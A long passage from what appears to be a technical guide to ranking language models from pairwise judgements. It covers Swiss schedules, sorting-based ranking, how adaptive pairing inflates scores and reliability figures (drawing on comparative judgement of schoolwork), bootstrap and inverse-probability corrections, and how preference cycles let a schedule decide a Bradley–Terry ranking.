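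If each round uses a new prompt, all twelve models answer the same 500 prompts, so no model gets an easier set of questions. It also means no pair is compared mainly on programming while another is compared mainly on film recommendations. But each of the 6,000 answers is used in only one comparison, which is wasteful if answers cost more to produce than to judge.

Matching models with nearby opponents becomes more useful as the range of ratings in the pool widens. If some models are 400 points or more behind the leaders, the team already knows who will win many of the matches, and the money is better spent on closer pairs. It is often sensible to give most judgements to pairs within about 200 points of each other and spread the rest evenly over the pool.

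### Swiss rounds with noisy judges

A Swiss schedule avoids one-sided matches without a rating threshold. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used one to rank nine models by the jokes they wrote for 300 prompts in one benchmark and 400 in another, with language models as judges. The scheduler pairs models with similar provisional scores and favours pairs that have been compared less often than planned. The provisional scores are used only for pairing, and the final ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry fit to all the results.

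Ajayi and Mitra ran the full round-robin of 36 pairs per prompt, then compared it with two shorter schedules. The last column shows how many of the 36 pairs of models changed order in their main judge's rankings. The number was the same on both benchmarks.

| Schedule | Pairs per prompt | Share of the full cost | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 36 | 100% | – |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 33% | 3 |
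| Swiss, two rounds | 8 | 22% | 5 |

Only the models ranked between the best one and the two worst changed places, so three rounds would be good enough for many purposes.

Two rounds seem less reliable. In the full round-robin on the smaller benchmark, Kimi K2 was 142 points ahead of GPT OSS 120B, but after two rounds it was behind. The shorter schedule still had 2,400 judgements, which should estimate the gap between two models with a standard error of 20 to 25 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. The choice of opponents may have distorted the scores, or a single strength per model may not fit the results. Later sections cover both problems.

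Ajayi and Mitra evaluate the schedules mainly by whether two different judges produce the same ranking, which is a poor guide to accuracy. On the larger benchmark, the two judges produced identical rankings after two rounds, but that ranking ordered five pairs of models differently from the full round-robin. Both judges saw the same matches, so they could share any error that came from the schedule.

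*DR-Arena* shows that a Swiss schedule saves few matches in a small pool. In that study, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked six agents that do web research and write reports. They started from a common rule for Swiss tournaments, which sets the number of rounds at log2(n) for n entrants, rounded up. The rule gives three rounds for six agents, but they ran four to reduce the effect of chance, with the same 30 tasks in every match. Four rounds cover 12 of the 15 possible pairs, so the schedule needed only a fifth fewer matches than a round-robin.

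The resulting order matched a public leaderboard except for one swap between neighbours. With only six agents, that is limited evidence for the schedule.

The log2(n) rule comes from games with reliable results. If the stronger entrant always wins, each round halves the number of unbeaten entrants. With eight entrants, four are unbeaten after one round, two after two rounds and one after three, and that one is the best. Even then, log2(n) rounds are only enough to identify the winner, not to rank everyone. Twelve models can finish in about 479 million orders, but the 24 matches in four rounds have only about 17 million possible sets of results, too few to distinguish every order. Ranking all twelve takes at least 29 matches, even if every result is correct.

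When judges are noisy, even the best model may lose a match. If the team collects 125 judgements per match, a model that leads every opponent by 100 points will almost certainly win all four of its matches, but one that leads by only 10 points will win each match about 63% of the time and all four about 15% of the time.

Playing more rounds with fewer judgements in each can correct early mistakes without increasing the total number of judgements. For example, the team could play ten rounds with 50 judgements per match. But a round-robin of twelve models takes only eleven rounds, so the Swiss system saves few rounds in a pool that size. It can save more in a pool of 50 or 100 models, where a round-robin takes 49 or 99 rounds.

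### Ranking by sorting

A computer that sorts a list of numbers doesn't compare every pair, because earlier comparisons make many later ones unnecessary. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, most of them at Google, apply the same idea to language models. One of the methods they use is merge sort:

1. Treat each model as a list with one entry, and put the lists into pairs.
2. Merge each pair of lists by comparing the top models. The winner takes the next place in the merged list, and the model below it moves up.
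3. When one list is empty, add the rest of the other in its existing order.
4. Merge the resulting lists in the same way until only one remains.

Merge sort needs at most 33 of the 66 possible pairs for 12 models and at most 213 of the 1,035 for 46 models, so it skips a larger share of the pairs as the pool grows. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tested quicksort, which compares one model with all the others, splits those others into a better group and a worse group, and repeats the process within each group.

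Sorting normally assumes that every comparison gives the right answer. The method makes this roughly true by using a full e-value test, as described in the previous section, for each comparison, so closely matched pairs get more judgements. With a permitted error rate of 5% and well-chosen bets, a test takes about 20 judgements for a gap of 200 points, 75 for 100 points, 300 for 50 points and 1,800 for 20 points.

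Sorting requires too many judgements because it can't avoid the hardest pairs. To establish a complete order, a sort must compare every model with its neighbour in the final ranking. If twelve models are evenly spaced over 200 points, comparing the eleven pairs of neighbours alone would take about 24,000 judgements, eight times the team's budget.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues respond by allowing more errors where they matter least. They first collect 20 judgements on a pair to estimate the size of the gap and how fast evidence will accumulate. They then set a looser threshold for pairs that are nearly tied or would need many judgements to resolve. Putting two almost equal models in the wrong order does little harm.

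Tests of the method used three collections of recorded judgements. Two come from Arena, including a smaller one called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and the third is UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data. The measure of a ranking's quality is the average win rate of the higher-ranked model over all pairs, so a random order scores 50%.

| Data | Models | Share of judgements used | Quality after sorting | Quality with all data |
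|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 46 | 9.7% | 60.1–61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.7–21.8% | 58.3–59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8–7.6% | 74.5–74.7% | 75.0% |

The ranges cover merge sort and quicksort, and the last column is a Bradley–Terry fit to every judgement. Sorting comes close to the full fit with 7% to 22% of the data, although the scale makes the differences look small. On the Arena data, the full fit is 12.6 points better than a random order, and the sorted rankings achieve 80% to 87% of that improvement. On UltraFeedback, they achieve at least 98%.

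### How much the choice of prompts adds

Within each test, the method also favours prompts that a language model expects to produce a clear winner, as in the previous section. To separate this from the effect of sorting, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiment with random prompts. These are the shares of the judgements that quicksort used:

| Prompts | Permitted error | Arena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
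|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Same for every pair | 15.6% | 28.4% | 14.5% |
| Selected | Same for every pair | 15.0% | 29.7% | 11.5% |
| Random | Varies by pair | 13.4% | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| Selected | Varies by pair | 9.7% | 21.8% | 6.8% |

Sorting and stopping early on clear pairs account for most of the saving, cutting the number of judgements to between 14% and 28% of the original. Selecting prompts makes little difference when every pair has the same permitted error, and on PPE it slightly increases the number of judgements. When the permitted error varies between pairs, selecting prompts removes another 20% to 43% of the judgements.

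Part of the remaining gain comes from tolerating more mistakes. When every pair had the same permitted error rate, set to the average of the variable rates, quicksort used 11.1% of the Arena data. Varying the rate between pairs lowered this only to 9.7%. On UltraFeedback it saved more, lowering the share from 11.9% to 6.8%.

Selecting prompts is cheap where it works. The language model cost $22 to $280 per ranking, or 2 to 10 cents for each human judgement saved. The method requires a stock of prompts to choose from, so a site like Arena, where visitors type their own, couldn't use it directly.

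A poor selection rule can do worse than choosing prompts at random. The rule from the previous section, which favours the most uncertain preferences, needed fewer judgements than random choice in only 12% of trials on the Arena data, 38% on PPE and 17% on UltraFeedback. This was partly due to poor predictions. With predictions from the language model, the same rule beat random choice in 68% of trials on UltraFeedback, but it still did worse than random choice on the other two collections.

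### What the savings on recorded votes mean

These percentages all come from replaying judgements that people or models had already made, so they depend on how many judgements each collection contains. If Arena had recorded twice as many votes on the same models, the same number of judgements would have been about 5% of the total instead of 9.7%. PPE has the highest percentage in the table and the fewest judgements per pair, about 78.

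Ranking the 46 Arena models by sorting took roughly 9,000 judgements, or about 400 per model, since each judgement involves two models. Ranking the 19 models in PPE took about 2,600. Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes per model would require 23,000 votes for a pool of 46, but its method provides scores with error bars rather than only an order.

Merge sort can't choose its next pair until the current test has finished. This difficulty doesn't show up in a replay, but in a live evaluation with hundreds of judges working at the same time, the evaluator would have to run many merges in parallel or leave some judges waiting.

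Testing each pair also doesn't guarantee a correct order. In theory, the chance of any mistake in the ranking is at most the sum of the error rates allowed for the pairs the sort compares. With 5% per pair and up to 213 pairs, that sum can exceed 10, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. The version with variable rates allowed even more error on average. If preferences form cycles, as they do in the Arena data, even a sort without mistakes can give different rankings from different starting orders.

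Many of the mistakes are harmless. On PPE, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues examined the top ten models, which form 45 pairs. The sorted ranking put ten pairs in the wrong order, but for nine of those, even the complete data couldn't show which model was better.

With the same number of judgements, SERPANT, the method that limits the chance of any false claim, settled none of the pairs in the Arena data, 0.6% in PPE and 37% in UltraFeedback. SERPANT is slower because it spreads judgements over all unsettled pairs, but its output also differs from that of sorting. It leaves a pair open until the evidence is strong, while sorting always returns a complete order, even when the order of some pairs is little more than a guess. Sorting may suit a team that has to publish one list on a small budget, but it is a poor choice if the team will be held to each claim in the list.

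### Adding one model to a ranked pool

Most evaluations add one new model to an existing ranking, so the provisional ranking that seeding and matchmaking need is already available. Suppose the twelve models are ranked, evenly spaced over 600 Elo points, and the team has 300 judgements for a thirteenth. The following procedure combines placement matches, matches against nearby opponents, and some matches spread evenly across the ranking.

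1. **Check that the old results still apply.** The old models must be the same versions as before, and the new judgements should use the same mix of prompts and the same kind of judge. Otherwise the newcomer's rating will partly reflect the change in conditions.
2. **Place the newcomer roughly.** Compare it ten times each with four models spread over the ranking, such as those in 2nd, 5th, 8th and 11th place, and fit one rating to all 40 results. The standard error is then about 60 points if the newcomer belongs in the middle and 75 if it belongs at the top. Unlike a search by halves, this doesn't depend on getting the first opponent right.
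3. **Spend most of the rest on nearby opponents.** Give about 210 judgements to models within roughly 150 points of the provisional rating, starting with the least-compared pairs, and update the rating after every batch. In this pool that means between three and six opponents. Using several protects the rating from one opponent against which the newcomer happens to do unusually well or badly.
4. **Keep some comparisons random.** Draw opponents for the last 50 or so judgements from the whole pool, mixed in with the others from the start. They guard against a wrong placement and show whether the newcomer's results against distant models fit its rating.
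5. **Refit the whole pool.** Fit all the old and new results together, since the new comparisons also carry some information about the old models. Record the probability with which each pair was drawn, because the corrections in the next section need it.

For a newcomer in the middle of the ranking, this gives a standard error of about 21 points, or a margin of about 42 points either way, not counting the uncertainty in the other models' ratings. That is precise enough to place the newcomer within one or two positions when neighbours are 55 points apart. Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes would narrow the margin to about 22 points.

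If the team only needs the model's position in the ranking, it can use binary search, which takes at most four tests for a pool of twelve. Tests against models with very different ratings are short, but a test against a neighbour 27 points away would take about 1,000 judgements at a 5% error rate. The team should therefore decide beforehand how small a gap must be to count as a tie.

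## How adaptive pairing distorts scores and error bars

Adaptive pairing uses earlier results to choose each item's opponents. Those results depend partly on luck, so luck also affects the pairings, which can distort both the scores and their error bars. The clearest evidence comes from school assessment, where researchers have paired pupils' work much as a Swiss tournament pairs chess players.

### Pairing schoolwork like chess players

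The method, adaptive comparative judgement, grew out of a 2004–2010 project at Goldsmiths, University of London. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the project's main trial, in which 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of design work. For the first four rounds, the software paired portfolios with equal numbers of wins. It then estimated every portfolio's strength after each round and looked for pairs about 0.67 log-odds units (116 Elo points) apart. At that distance, the better portfolio is a 2-to-1 favourite, and a comparison still gives about 90% as much information as an even match.

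The judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs, and the reported reliability was 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges. Alastair Pollitt, who helped develop adaptive comparative judgement, argued that it was more reliable than conventional marking.

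These figures are values of scale separation reliability. It estimates how much of the spread in the items' estimated strengths comes from real differences between them:

reliability = (variance of the estimates − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimates.

In the Goldsmiths trial, the estimates had a standard deviation of almost 3 log-odds units and a typical standard error of 0.67, which gives (9 − 0.45) / 9 = 0.95.

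The formula uses the observed spread of the estimates, even if the pairing rule has inflated it. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 and the average squared standard error is 0.5, so that the calculated reliability is 0.78. If the pairing rule doubles the spread and the standard errors stay the same, the calculated reliability rises to 0.94, although the estimates are no more accurate. Researchers can detect this in a simulation because they know the true strengths and can calculate the true reliability, which is the squared correlation between true and estimated strengths. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) lists adaptive pairing and differing standards among judges as conditions under which the usual statistic may be too high.

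### Bramley's simulation and the test with real essays

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, investigated the problem by simulation in 2015. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that adaptive pairing could produce a reliability above 0.8 even from random data. The correct figure would have been zero, because random results contain no information about quality.

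Pollitt replied that such simulations did not resemble real data. The objection is serious because the inflation depends on how much the items differ. If most comparisons have an obvious winner, luck decides few of them, so adaptive pairing has few chance results to amplify. Earlier adaptive studies had found very wide spreads, which suggested that real schoolwork varied enough to limit the inflation. Bramley considered this argument circular, because if adaptive pairing exaggerates spreads, it would have exaggerated those too.

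Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested the effect of adaptive pairing on 150 real essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. One group of examiners compared the essays under adaptive pairing and compared 20 of them again in a round-robin. A second group compared all 150 under random pairing.

| Pairing | Essays | Judgements per essay | Reliability |
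|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 150 | 14.4 | 0.97 |
| Round-robin | 20 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Random | 150 | 13.3 | 0.70 |

The final analysis changed the two lower figures slightly, to 0.84 and 0.72. The round-robin measured how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. Even after that correction, the adaptive study appears more reliable than the random one, so adaptive pairing may have added some real precision. But the random study's scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for other essays by the same pupils. The two studies had different judges, so this small difference may mean nothing. If the adaptive scores had been as reliable as 0.97 suggests, however, they should have agreed with the marks clearly better than the random study's scores did.

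Another way to check reliability is to have two teams judge the same work separately. If both teams value the same qualities, the correlation between their scores should be about equal to the reliability. Kimbell describes this check on essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. Reliability was 0.95, but the correlation between the teams was 0.64. Some of that gap could come from the teams disagreeing about what makes a good essay. In two studies of mathematics work that used the same software, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87 with a reliability of about 0.9, so the inflation isn't always large.

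### The software makers' response

Digital Assess, the company that then ran the software, accepted there was a problem. Its investigation, which Rangel-Smith and Lynch published in 2018, simulated 100 items over 40 rounds. The inflation was greatest in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 log-odds units between paired items, or about 260 to 430 Elo points. They also recommended waiting for 15 rounds with the smaller gap, or 12 with the larger, before trusting the reliability figure.

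This solution gives up much of the benefit of adaptive pairing. A comparison across a gap of 1.5 units gives 60% of the maximum information, and one across 2.5 units gives 28%. Random pairing gives about 50% on average when the items' strengths have a standard deviation of 1.9 units, which Bramley considers realistic. The smaller gap is therefore only slightly better than random pairing, and the larger one is worse. Adaptive pairing keeps a clear advantage when the items' strengths vary much more widely. In the company's simulations of expert judges, it reached a given reliability about ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

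Bramley agreed that the smaller gap and 15 rounds would remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble when random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more judging. Kimbell would rather adjust how adaptive the pairing is than abandon it. No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own.

RM Education now owns the software. In RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, the company assures users they can trust the results. It cites a 2025 study of spoken language in which high reliability figures agreed with a split-half check, which compares scores from two halves of the data. This is better evidence than the reliability figure alone, but it comes from one study, as summarized by the seller.

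Scale separation reliability can still be useful. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that it is a fair proxy for agreement between judges if researchers require at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. They found ten comparisons per item generally sufficient, whereas *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41. A team that collects 3,000 pairwise judgements on twelve models averages 500 per model, far more than either figure.

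### Why a lucky start lasts

Suppose judges compare 100 equally good essays, so that every result is a coin toss. After ten rounds of random pairing, about five essays will have won at least eight comparisons. An essay with eight wins and two losses against average opponents gets an estimate of about 240 Elo points above average, although its true lead is zero.

If pairing stays random, the essay will probably win about five of its next ten comparisons. It will then have 13 wins out of 20, and its estimate will fall to about 110 points. More comparisons would further reduce the effect of the early luck.

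Under adaptive pairing, the essay's next opponents are others with high estimates, most of which were also lucky. It again wins about five out of ten, but an even record against highly rated opponents keeps its estimate near 240 points. The lucky essays mostly meet each other, and those results can't show that the whole group is rated too high. The same happens in reverse at the bottom, so the scale stretches at both ends.

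Hamilton and Tawn, in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, give a similar explanation for items that really are strong. When two strong items of nearly equal quality meet, one has to win, and beating a strong opponent pushes the winner's estimate very high. Their win rates would correct this if the two met often enough, but most assessments have too few comparisons.

Adaptive pairing is safer for adding one new model to a pool with well-established ratings than for ranking a whole pool of new models from the first round. Suppose a new AI model has the same lucky start and then meets ten established models that really are 240 points above average. It will win about two of the ten, and its estimate will fall to about 120 points, much as it would under random pairing.

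### Same likelihood, different estimates

It might seem that the Bradley–Terry fit must be wrong for adaptive data, but the formula for the fit doesn't change. The probability of everything that happened in an evaluation is a product of two parts:

P(results and pairs) = P(results, given the pairs) × P(pairs, given the earlier results).

The probability of the data combines the probability of each result with the probability of choosing each pair, given the earlier results. Only the first depends on the items' strengths, because the pairing rule uses the earlier results and not the true strengths. So if a random and an adaptive evaluation happen to produce identical pairs and results, the strengths that make the data most probable are the same for both.

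Over many repetitions, adaptive pairing produces extreme sets of results more often, so the estimates are too extreme on average. This bias is in the sampling distribution of the estimates, while the likelihood function is unchanged.

Hamilton and Tawn compare the bias caused by adaptive pairing to the bias caused by a stopping rule in coin tossing. Someone who tosses a fair coin ten times and reports the share of heads will be right on average. Someone who tosses until the first head will report 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, depending on the number of tosses, and those reports average 69%. Both use the same formula, so the bias comes from the stopping rule.

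Adaptive pairing also distorts error bars. The usual standard errors are calculated as if the schedule were fixed in advance, but under adaptive pairing it depends on earlier results, which are partly luck. With few comparisons, scores that are spread too far apart can therefore look precise.

To measure the bias, Hamilton and Tawn simulated evaluations of 100 items over 20 rounds, with each item compared once per round. The true strengths had a standard deviation of 2 log-odds units. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of three strength distributions and two pairing rules, random and Swiss. They analysed the results with each of four penalties, which pull extreme estimates towards the middle. Under random pairing, all four kept the bias small. Under Swiss pairing, the estimates were too high for strong items and too low for weak ones with every penalty, though one penalty gave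 roughly the right overall spread.

### A penalty suited to adaptive schedules

The penalty that worked best, the α-adjustment, gives each item a small number α of imaginary wins and the same number of imaginary losses, spread evenly over all the other items. A more common penalty, the ε-adjustment, moves each item's win total slightly towards half its comparisons.

The α- and ε-adjustments behave differently under adaptive pairing. Take an item that would win 90% of its comparisons against the whole pool, and set both α and ε to 0.3. Under random pairing, each adjustment takes about 0.24 wins off the item's total. Under Swiss pairing, the item meets stronger opponents and might win only 60%. The ε-adjustment then takes off 0.06 wins, because it depends only on the item's share of wins. The α-adjustment still takes off 0.24, because it depends on how the item would do against the whole pool.

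Hamilton and Tawn then reanalysed the data from the 150 English essays. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated strengths, in log-odds units. It includes results for Firth's correction, which is a general method of reducing bias, and for a penalty that gives every item a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against an imaginary average item.

| Penalty | Adaptive study | Random study | All data |
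|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | No finite value | 1.52 |
| Firth's correction | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment, ε = 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary average item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Without a penalty, the standard deviation of the essay scores was 4.60 under adaptive pairing and 1.52 on all the data. An essay one standard deviation above another would win 99% of their comparisons if the standard deviation were 4.60, and 82% if it were 1.52. Even 1.52 may be slightly too high, because the combined data include the adaptive study.

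A penalty needs no extra comparisons and hardly any computing, but its strength is hard to choose. In the essay data, α = 0.5 was needed to correct the scale in the adaptive study, but the same value shrinks the scale too much under random pairing. The right value depends on the pairing rule and the true spread of strengths, and an evaluator usually doesn't know the spread beforehand.

### Estimating the bias by simulation

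Instead of guessing the size of the bias, an evaluator can estimate it with a bootstrap, which here means simulating the whole evaluation many times:

1. Fit the strengths to the real results, preferably with the α-adjustment.
2. Treat these estimates as the truth and simulate the evaluation again with the same pairing rule. For a Swiss schedule, keep the real first-round pairs and let the later pairs follow from the simulated results.
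3. Fit the strengths to the simulated results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 40 times, and find the average difference between the simulated estimates and the original ones.
5. Subtract that difference from the original estimates.

Suppose a model's original estimate is 300 points above average, and its mean estimate across the simulated evaluations is 340. The pairing rule seems to add about 40 points, so the corrected estimate is 260.

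In tests by Hamilton and Tawn, this brought the bias close to zero for all three distributions of strength and substantially reduced the errors under Swiss pairing. It also worked well whichever penalty they used for the first fit. The simulated estimates can also provide error bars that account for the pairing rule.

The bootstrap takes more computing than a penalty, although the simulations can run in parallel. It also requires an exact record of the pairing rule, which can be harder to meet. Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply it to the English essays because they didn't have the details of the algorithm. An AI team that writes its own scheduler can meet this requirement by saving the code and settings. The method also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges' preferences, because it uses that model to simulate results.

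### Inverse-probability weighting

If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, the pairing rule also distorts the scores in a way that more data doesn't fix. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A and C are even. No three ratings reproduce all of these win rates, so the fitted ratings are a compromise that depends on how often each pair is compared. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, A finishes about 23 Elo points ahead of B. If the pairing rule draws A against B only a fifth as often as the other pairs, B finishes about 30 points ahead of A, even though the preferences are the same.

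Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each result in inverse proportion to the chance that its pair was selected. In the example, each vote between A and B counts five times as much as a vote on another pair, and A again leads by 23 points. Arena says it reweights its votes for this purpose. The scores are then the ratings that fit best when every pair counts equally, however often each pair was selected.

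The correction requires the selection probability of every pair at each draw. It can't be used with a strict Swiss system or an ordinary sorting algorithm, because these give many pairs no chance of selection at a given step. One solution is to give every pair a minimum chance of selection and let the adaptive rule distribute the remaining probability.

The minimum matters because rare pairs get large weights, which magnify the noise in their results. The table shows the effect for twelve models and 3,000 judgements, assuming the adaptive rule spreads its share evenly over 22 of the 66 pairs and all results are equally noisy.

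| Minimum chance per pair | Expected judgements on a rare pair | Weight of a rare result compared with a common one | Evenly spread judgements that give equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (all pairs equal) | 45 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 30 | 2.5 | 2,480 |
| 0.5% | 15 | 7 | 1,390 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 43 | 290 |

With a minimum of 0.1%, the correction would waste about nine-tenths of the budget. The team would do better to choose a higher minimum or use a round-robin.

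*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise with a model judge. The judge predicts human preferences on many prompts that no person has rated, and human votes, weighted by inverse probability, correct the judge's bias. Rare pairs then add less noise because the weights apply mainly to the part of each vote that the judge did not predict. The method learns how much to rely on the judge for each pair and can ignore it where its predictions don't help.

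In their synthetic experiments, this cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without loss of precision, because the evaluator could select expensive comparisons less often. However, they also proved that when human preferences contain some noise, a pair's win rate can't be estimated with the usual precision if the chance of selecting that pair for a human vote approaches zero, however good the judge is.

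Inverse-probability weighting ensures that scores approach the right target as votes accumulate, but it isn't guaranteed to remove the stretching of scores that occurs with 15 or 20 comparisons per item.

### Evidence from language-model leaderboards

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether adaptive pairing stretches the scores on a language-model leaderboard. The evidence for that effect comes from studies of schoolwork and from simulations.

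Two published tests come close to measuring these distortions. Chiang and colleagues simulated how often Arena's confidence intervals contained the true scores, and they did so about as often as intended, regardless of the number of models. But the adaptive pairing rule was tested in a separate experiment, which measured how many votes it saved. Sargent and colleagues tested error bars under several adaptive rules, using real prompts, answers and scores from model judges together with simulated elements. Their weighted method gave valid results, but the experiment deals with unequal sampling and doesn't measure how far an ordinary fit stretches the scale.

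The stretching is probably small on a large leaderboard. This kind of bias is normally roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so a model with 1,000 votes should have far less than an essay with 14. Arena also draws most models with equal probability, which limits the influence of early luck. The risk is greater in a small evaluation that pairs new models by score from the start, or in one where models far apart in score never meet again after the first few rounds.

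Stretching mostly changes the distances between models, not their order, so it's unlikely to explain the reversal in HumorRank's two-round Swiss schedule. Unequal sampling of pairs whose results don't fit the Bradley–Terry model is a more plausible cause.

### Random comparisons kept aside

A team can test for both distortions in its own data by holding out a set of randomly paired comparisons. For example, it could reserve 300 of its 3,000 judgements for pairs drawn uniformly and spread them throughout data collection. It would not use their results in the pairing rule or the first fit.

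The team first checks the scale by using the adaptive ratings to predict the 300 reserved results and finding the single multiplier for all rating gaps that makes the predictions fit best. A multiplier near 1 means the scale is right, and a multiplier of 0.5 means the gaps are twice as wide as they should be. For twelve models evenly spaced over 600 Elo points, 300 comparisons determine the multiplier to within about ±0.23. That is precise enough to detect stretching similar to that in the essay study, but not an error of 10%.

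The order is harder to check because the reserved comparisons provide only four or five results per pair. A separate ranking based on them has a standard error of about 60 points per model, so it can show that a model is badly misplaced but not that two neighbours should swap. More reserved comparisons would reduce this error.

The check reduces precision only modestly because the team can add the reserved results to the final fit afterwards. In this pool, a random pair gives about two-thirds as much information as a pair of neighbours, so reserving 300 judgements for random pairs reduces precision about as much as losing 100 judgements. The real loss is probably smaller, since some of the random pairs link distant parts of the ranking.

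## Non-transitive preferences and their effect on rankings

Preferences among three models are non-transitive if they form a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Any ranking of the three then puts at least one pair in the wrong order.

### Cycles and milder misfits

The formal condition for a pool without cycles is weak stochastic transitivity. Toyoda (2026) defines it in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* as the requirement that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.

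The Bradley–Terry model also requires rating differences to add up. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each lead is about 70 Elo points, so A should lead C by about 140 points and beat it 69% of the time. If A beats C only 55% of the time, the order A, B, C still holds, but no three ratings can reproduce all three win rates.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test for this milder failure. The Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly only if the leads around every loop of models add up to zero, counting a deficit as negative. In the example, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 70 + 70 − 35 = 105 points. For a cycle in which each model beats the next 70% of the time, the sum is 3 × 147 = 441 points.

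Even the milder failure can put two models in the wrong order. In an example close to one of Xing's, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. If each pair meets 100 times, B gets 128 wins and A gets 120, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 20 points ahead of A, even though A is better than both rivals. Xing attributes such patterns to uneven attention, with judges easily seeing what is wrong with C when it is next to B but often missing what makes A better.

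### Where cycles come from

Judges who are each perfectly consistent can produce a cycle together. The Marquis de Condorcet wrote about such cycles in 1785, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that they are very common when the alternatives are almost equal. Suppose three judges rank three models like this:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
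| 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, so the combined votes form a cycle.

The same table applies to prompts. If coding prompts produce the order in the first row, writing prompts the second and factual questions the third, an equal mix gives a cycle in which each model beats the next 67% of the time. The cycle disappears once one kind of prompt makes up more than half of the total, because its order then decides every pair. Two leaderboards with the same models and equally good judges could therefore differ in whether they show a cycle if they use different mixes of prompts.

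The rows can also stand for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and brevity. A judge who picks whichever answer is better on most qualities can form a cycle, but one who adds up the qualities with fixed weights can't, because each answer then has a single total. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between language models, and concluded that cycles are widespread when accuracy and efficiency are combined. But its bar was low, because it counted a subject as cyclic if any of 20 combinations of three measures produced a cycle among any three models.

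A single model judge may behave like several judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model's choices mix several internally consistent orderings, and that pooling them makes the model look incoherent.

Other cycles appear in the data only by chance. If three models are equally good and a coin toss decides the winner of each pair, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. Unequal models also produce false cycles. If twelve models are evenly spaced over 200 Elo points and fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, about ten of the 220 possible groups of three will still appear to form a cycle with 45 judgements on each pair.

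Position bias can create a false cycle that doesn't go away with more data. Suppose three models are equally good, the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time, and the evaluator always shows A before B, B before C and C before A. Each model then wins 60% of its comparisons with the next. Showing each model first in half of each pair's comparisons removes the cycle.

### How a schedule can make a ranking

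When preferences form a cycle, the schedule can determine the whole Bradley–Terry ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The table shows two schedules, assuming each model wins exactly as often as expected.

| | Equal schedule | Uneven schedule |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 comparisons, A wins 70 | 80 comparisons, A wins 56 |
| B against C | 100 comparisons, B wins 70 | 10 comparisons, B wins 7 |
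| C against A | 100 comparisons, C wins 70 | 10 comparisons, C wins 7 |
| A's total | 100 wins out of 200 | 59 wins out of 90 |
| B's total | 100 wins out of 200 | 31 wins out of 90 |
| C's total | 100 wins out of 200 | 10 wins out of 20 |
| Ratings | A 0, B 0, C 0 | A +59, C 0, B −59 |

With the equal schedule, every model wins half of its comparisons and all three ratings are the same. With the uneven one, A gets most of its comparisons against the opponent it beats, and B gets most of its comparisons against the opponent it loses to. The fit has to match those totals. If A has a rating of x, C has 0 and B has −x, then A's expected number of wins is

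80 × P(win with a lead of 2x) + 10 × P(win with a lead of x) = 59,

which gives x = 59 Elo points. (That both numbers are 59 is a coincidence.)

The schedule alone produced this order. If B and C had met 80 times instead, B would be first, and if C and A had met 80 times, C would be first. Even after 10,000 comparisons with the same proportions of pairings, the fit would still put A 59 points ahead of C, with a standard error of about 8 points, although C wins 70% of their comparisons. The standard error measures the precision of the fit on the assumption that the rating model is correct.

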